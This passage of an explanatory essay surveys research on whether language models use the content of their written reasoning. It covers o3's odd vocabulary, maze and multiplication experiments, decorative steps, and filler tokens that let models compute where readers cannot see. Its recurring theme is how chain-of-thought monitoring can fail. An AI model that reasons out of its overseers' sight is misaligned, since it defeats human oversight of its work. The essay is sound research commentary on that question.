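Schoen also mentions complaints from users that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable start using their own terminology during long tasks. If the complaints are accurate, a mild form of the habit isn't unique to OpenAI's models. People also develop their own terms when they work on something for a long time.

Reports on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, describe a decline in how well people can monitor its reasoning. Odd vocabulary isn't necessarily the cause. In one comparison, o3's behaviour was easier to monitor from its chain of thought than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was, even though Claude wrote much cleaner English.

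### An experiment that would settle it

Deleting the words wouldn't show whether they carry content. Schoen expects o3 to do worse if "Myself" or "Redwood" is removed, but not if the fiftieth "illusions" in a row is removed. Nostalgebraist also expects deleting the words to cause trouble, because the model has adapted to them, but doubts that the long loops are worth the computation they use.

The retraining test that the SPAR researchers suggested would avoid this problem. For o3, researchers could use chains of thought from before its safety training, both unchanged and with the odd words deleted. Two more versions would help to separate meaning from extra computation:

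- In a plain version, they would replace each odd word with its most likely ordinary meaning, such as "graders" for "watchers".
- In a shuffled version, they would move the odd words around among the places where they occur, which keeps their number the same but destroys any message.

They would then compare four copies of the same starting model, each trained on one version, on new problems.

| Result | What it would suggest |
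|---|---|
| All four copies do equally well | The words contribute nothing |
| Only the copy without the words does worse | The words provide extra computation but no content |
| The shuffled and deleted versions do worse, and the plain one doesn't | The words carry content that people can already translate |
| Only the unchanged version does well | The words carry content that the plain version missed |

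The researchers should test loops and single words separately, since one may be useless and the other not. They would also need to check the result on o3 itself, because a new model might learn to use words that o3 ignores. They could stop o3 partway through a problem, replace one odd word with its plain meaning or with another odd word, and let it continue hundreds of times from each version. If the plain replacement left its answers unchanged and the other one didn't, o3 would be using the word's meaning. For now, only OpenAI or researchers it gives access to could run this part.

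## Readable reasoning whose words may do no work

If researchers replaced every odd word in o3's reasoning with a plain one, people could read it easily, but they still wouldn't know whether the model used the content. Ordinary sentences may contribute nothing to the answer that follows them. (That is a separate question from whether a model's words have literal meaning, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny for all of them.)

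### Mazes solved with the wrong working

Some of the clearest experiments come from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small language models, with about 380 million weights, to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. An answer is correct if the path reaches the goal without crossing a wall.

A standard search procedure called A* can solve these mazes. For each square it might explore next, it adds the number of steps taken so far to the distance that would remain if there were no walls. A square five steps from the start, with the goal three columns and four rows away, gets 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. The procedure explores the square with the lowest total first. It can print a record of every square it considers, and the researchers used these records as chains of thought. The records follow exact rules, unlike English, so a program can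 check every line.

The researchers trained three models on 500,000 mazes. The first learned to write only the path, and the second the A* record and then the path. The third learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but each record came from a different maze. The researchers then tested the models on new mazes of the same kind, on mazes with long corridors, and on caves with open rooms.

| What the model learned to write | Same kind of maze | Long corridors | Caves |
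|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct record, then path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Another maze's record, then path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The third model's own records were always invalid, yet it did about as well as the second. Outcome-based reinforcement learning then raised its score on the familiar mazes to 99.5 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for the second model, but all its records were still invalid.

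These models evidently needed to write something before the path, but it didn't have to be about the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that the records helped because they followed a consistent pattern, since models did worse when trained on a mix of correct and mismatched records. Alternatively, the records, which can run to thousands of tokens, may have helped by giving the model more computation before its first move. Training a fourth model to write an equal number of dots in place of the record would test this, but the researchers report no such run.

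They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and describe the results as largely consistent with the others. The comparison is uninformative on the familiar mazes, because the model got 99.7 per cent right without any record. Only correct records helped on the mazes with long corridors, where the model scored 78.2 per cent with the path only, 76.6 per cent with mismatched records and 99.3 per cent with correct ones.

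### What the group concludes

In *Position*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that people should stop calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that this text improves answers and that people can sometimes interpret it. But they argue that it may resemble human reasoning only because models learn from human writing, so users can't rely on it to judge whether an answer is right. They want people to verify the answer itself.

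In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares a model's reasoning text to mumbling to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that OpenAI's model "is reasoning like a human would". The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that failures in small open models may not occur in the newest ones.

The maze experiments show that text can help a model without being about the problem, but not that this usually happens. In the third model's training, the content of the records never helped to predict the path, so nothing taught the model to use it. When a model learns from correct reasoning, the content does help with prediction, so researchers need to test whether ordinary models use it on ordinary problems.

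### Which steps change the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did this with maths problems. They cut off a chain of thought just before a step, let the model continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step:

importance = P(original answer, after the step) − P(original answer, before the step)

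If reaching the original answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this is the change in expected reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the step's *advantage*.

While solving a geometry problem, one model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Although the two steps look much alike, the first didn't change the probability of reaching the model's final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent because the model had found a wrong sign.

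Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent confident that it had changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only 1.8 per cent of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote in its ordinary mode qualified. The researchers asked larger language models to pick these steps out from the text. Even the best judge's score was only about a ninth of what a perfect judge could get, given the noise in the measurements. They then trained models specifically for the task and looked at the half per cent of steps that these ranked as most important:

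| Share of the chosen steps that were consequential | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | about 2% | about 2% |
| Trained models | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Approximate limit set by noise | 61–62% | 72% |

The trained models may have done better on wrong solutions because the consequential step there is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. On correct solutions, the readable text was a poor guide to which steps were consequential. Using a larger model as the trained judge made little difference.

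The other 98 per cent of steps may still contribute to the answer. If a model gets the right answer in 49 of 50 continuations from any point, no step can score much above zero for importance. This is true even of a step that works out a number on which everything later depends, because the model would almost certainly have written that number anyway. Du and colleagues make this point too, and distinguish importance from logical necessity.

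It also weakens one of their conclusions. When they switched on Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24 to 61 per cent. They describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". But the 50 continuations contain reasoning too, so the model may just reliably reason its way to the answer.

Their best example of reasoning that doesn't affect the answer comes from moral judgements. They gave the model 100 stories whose authors most people considered in the wrong. A hint that the author was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37 to 95 per cent. It also cut the share of responses containing a consequential step from 58 to 15 per cent. In most cases, the hint had probably settled the answer before the model wrote its moral reasoning. Making the model answer immediately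 would help to confirm this.

### Steps a model can do without

Another way to test a step is to change its content. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly altered the numbers in a step and made the model answer immediately. They measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with their numbers altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes.

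The second measurement matters for steps that repeat earlier work. Suppose altering a check lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they aren't. The score is (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16, so the check contributes, even though the model could usually do without it.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60 per cent of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were checks of the model's own work. In one example, the check was correct, but the model still gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers before it.

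Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved Nemotron's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This cut was more careful than Jose's, which removed everything in QwQ's text after the gibberish began.

But a model may have needed a step to produce its reasoning even if the step can be deleted from the finished text. For example, if the model answers right after writing "Let's try polar coordinates", that sentence has little effect on the answer. It can also be deleted once the model has written out the calculation in polar coordinates. Without the sentence, though, the model might never have started that calculation.

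Training on shortened text partly answers this objection, because the model then has to write the solution without the deleted steps. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-weight model on 300 shortened examples. Its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent, while the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488. They report this as a 66 per cent reduction, but it is actually one third. That is still a large reduction with no measured loss of accuracy, at least in maths.

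### Dots instead of words

Even a row of dots, used as filler tokens, can give a network extra computation before it answers. The calculations at the dots run in parallel. If a network has four layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a hundred dots let it do many four-step calculations at once, but not a five-step one. If it writes down a number instead, that number goes back into the first layer and the network can build on it. A dot can't pass on a result this way because it is the same whatever the network calculated.

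*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a problem that suits this kind of computation. The model receives a list of numbers and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring tens. For example, 15, 72 and 23 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. A list of 12 numbers has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs, so each dot can add one pair, and the next layer can check for a third number that completes the triple.

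A four-layer model with 34 million weights learned to solve this perfectly with dots but failed without them, even after five times as much training. Dots also raised its accuracy to 94 per cent on a task of counting matching pairs in a disguised list, where the instructions for undoing the disguise came only at the end of the list.

The model learned to use dots only when its training also included worked solutions made of independent pieces, and not when each step in those solutions depended on earlier ones. Dots also can't replace written steps on every problem. According to Pfau and colleagues, a long enough chain of thought would let such a network work out in general whether a series of links connects two points, but dots wouldn't.

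Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but some later models benefit from it without special training. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that counting "1 2 3" and so on before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition maths from 45 to 51 per cent. Redwood's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop* found that filler produced large gains for the most capable models on questions that require using one fact to find the next. But *Think Fast* (2026) found that filler had practically no effect across a wide range of benchmarks, although repeating the question helped some models a little.

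Extra computation isn't the whole explanation either. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a counting task on which a list of animals helped Qwen3-235B a lot and a list of Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. If only the number of tokens mattered, the two should have helped about equally. On multiplication, filler still helped when the researchers kept information from the earlier text from reaching it, so the model can't have been working on the problem at those tokens.

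In other cases the model does use filler tokens to compute. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports recovering the intermediate values of a calculation from the activations at filler tokens, which were dots, and finding that those activations affected the answer. Nobody could have found these values by reading the dots, but people could understand them once decoded.

### A sum that needs its written steps

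The main reply to Kambhampati's group is that some problems are too long to solve in one pass through the network, so the model has to write down intermediate results and use them. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this with long multiplication. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B had to answer directly, it began to struggle at multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. When it wrote out the steps, it was almost always right.

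To find out whether the model used those steps, they changed a number partway through and let it continue. One line of a longer multiplication required 8493 × 7:

1. 3 × 7 = 21. Write 1 and carry 2.
2. 9 × 7 = 63, plus 2 makes 65. Write 5 and carry 6.
3. 4 × 7 = 28, plus 6 makes 34. Write 4 and carry 3.
4. 8 × 7 = 56, plus 3 makes 59. The result is 59,451.

The researchers changed the first carry from 2 to 4. The second step should then give 67 instead of 65, and the result should be 59,471, which is what the model wrote. A person who understood the text could have predicted the new result exactly, which is good evidence that the model was using the number as a carry.

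The model didn't use every number this way. When the researchers changed a carry while it was multiplying 7967 by 1, the next digit changed, but the result of the line didn't. The model had apparently learned to copy 7967 instead of collecting the digits. Even in a calculation this simple, some of the written steps didn't affect the result.

The model needed the intermediate results, but they didn't have to be readable. It did as well or better when the researchers trained it on steps with the words removed, leaving only numbers and symbols. It also did about as well when each intermediate result was a list of numbers fed directly into the network instead of text.

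The researchers had trained their model on correct working, and Valmeekam and colleagues had trained theirs on useless records. The two experiments suggest that training determines whether a model uses the content of its text, so neither shows how much an ordinary reasoning model relies on that content.

A problem's difficulty gives some indication of whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates that without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solves half of the maths problems that would take a typical AIME contestant 3.5 minutes. (The model itself estimated the times, so they are rough.) On much harder problems it presumably has to write something down, so the text is more likely to include reasoning it uses. But the length of problem that models can solve without written reasoning has been doubling every nine months, so they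 can do more and more work that leaves no text for a person to check.

### Readers' trust

People can therefore understand a text that doesn't help to produce the answer. The written carry and the check were equally readable, but the model used only the carry. The lists of numbers that replaced the written results were useful even though people couldn't read them. A clear chain of thought is weak evidence that anyone understands the model unless someone has changed the text and seen the answer change as expected.

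People seem to treat readable reasoning as stronger evidence than it is. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a model's answers but couldn't check them independently. Those who also saw the reasoning, or a summary of it, trusted the answers more, whether right or wrong, and so accepted more wrong answers than those who saw only the answers.
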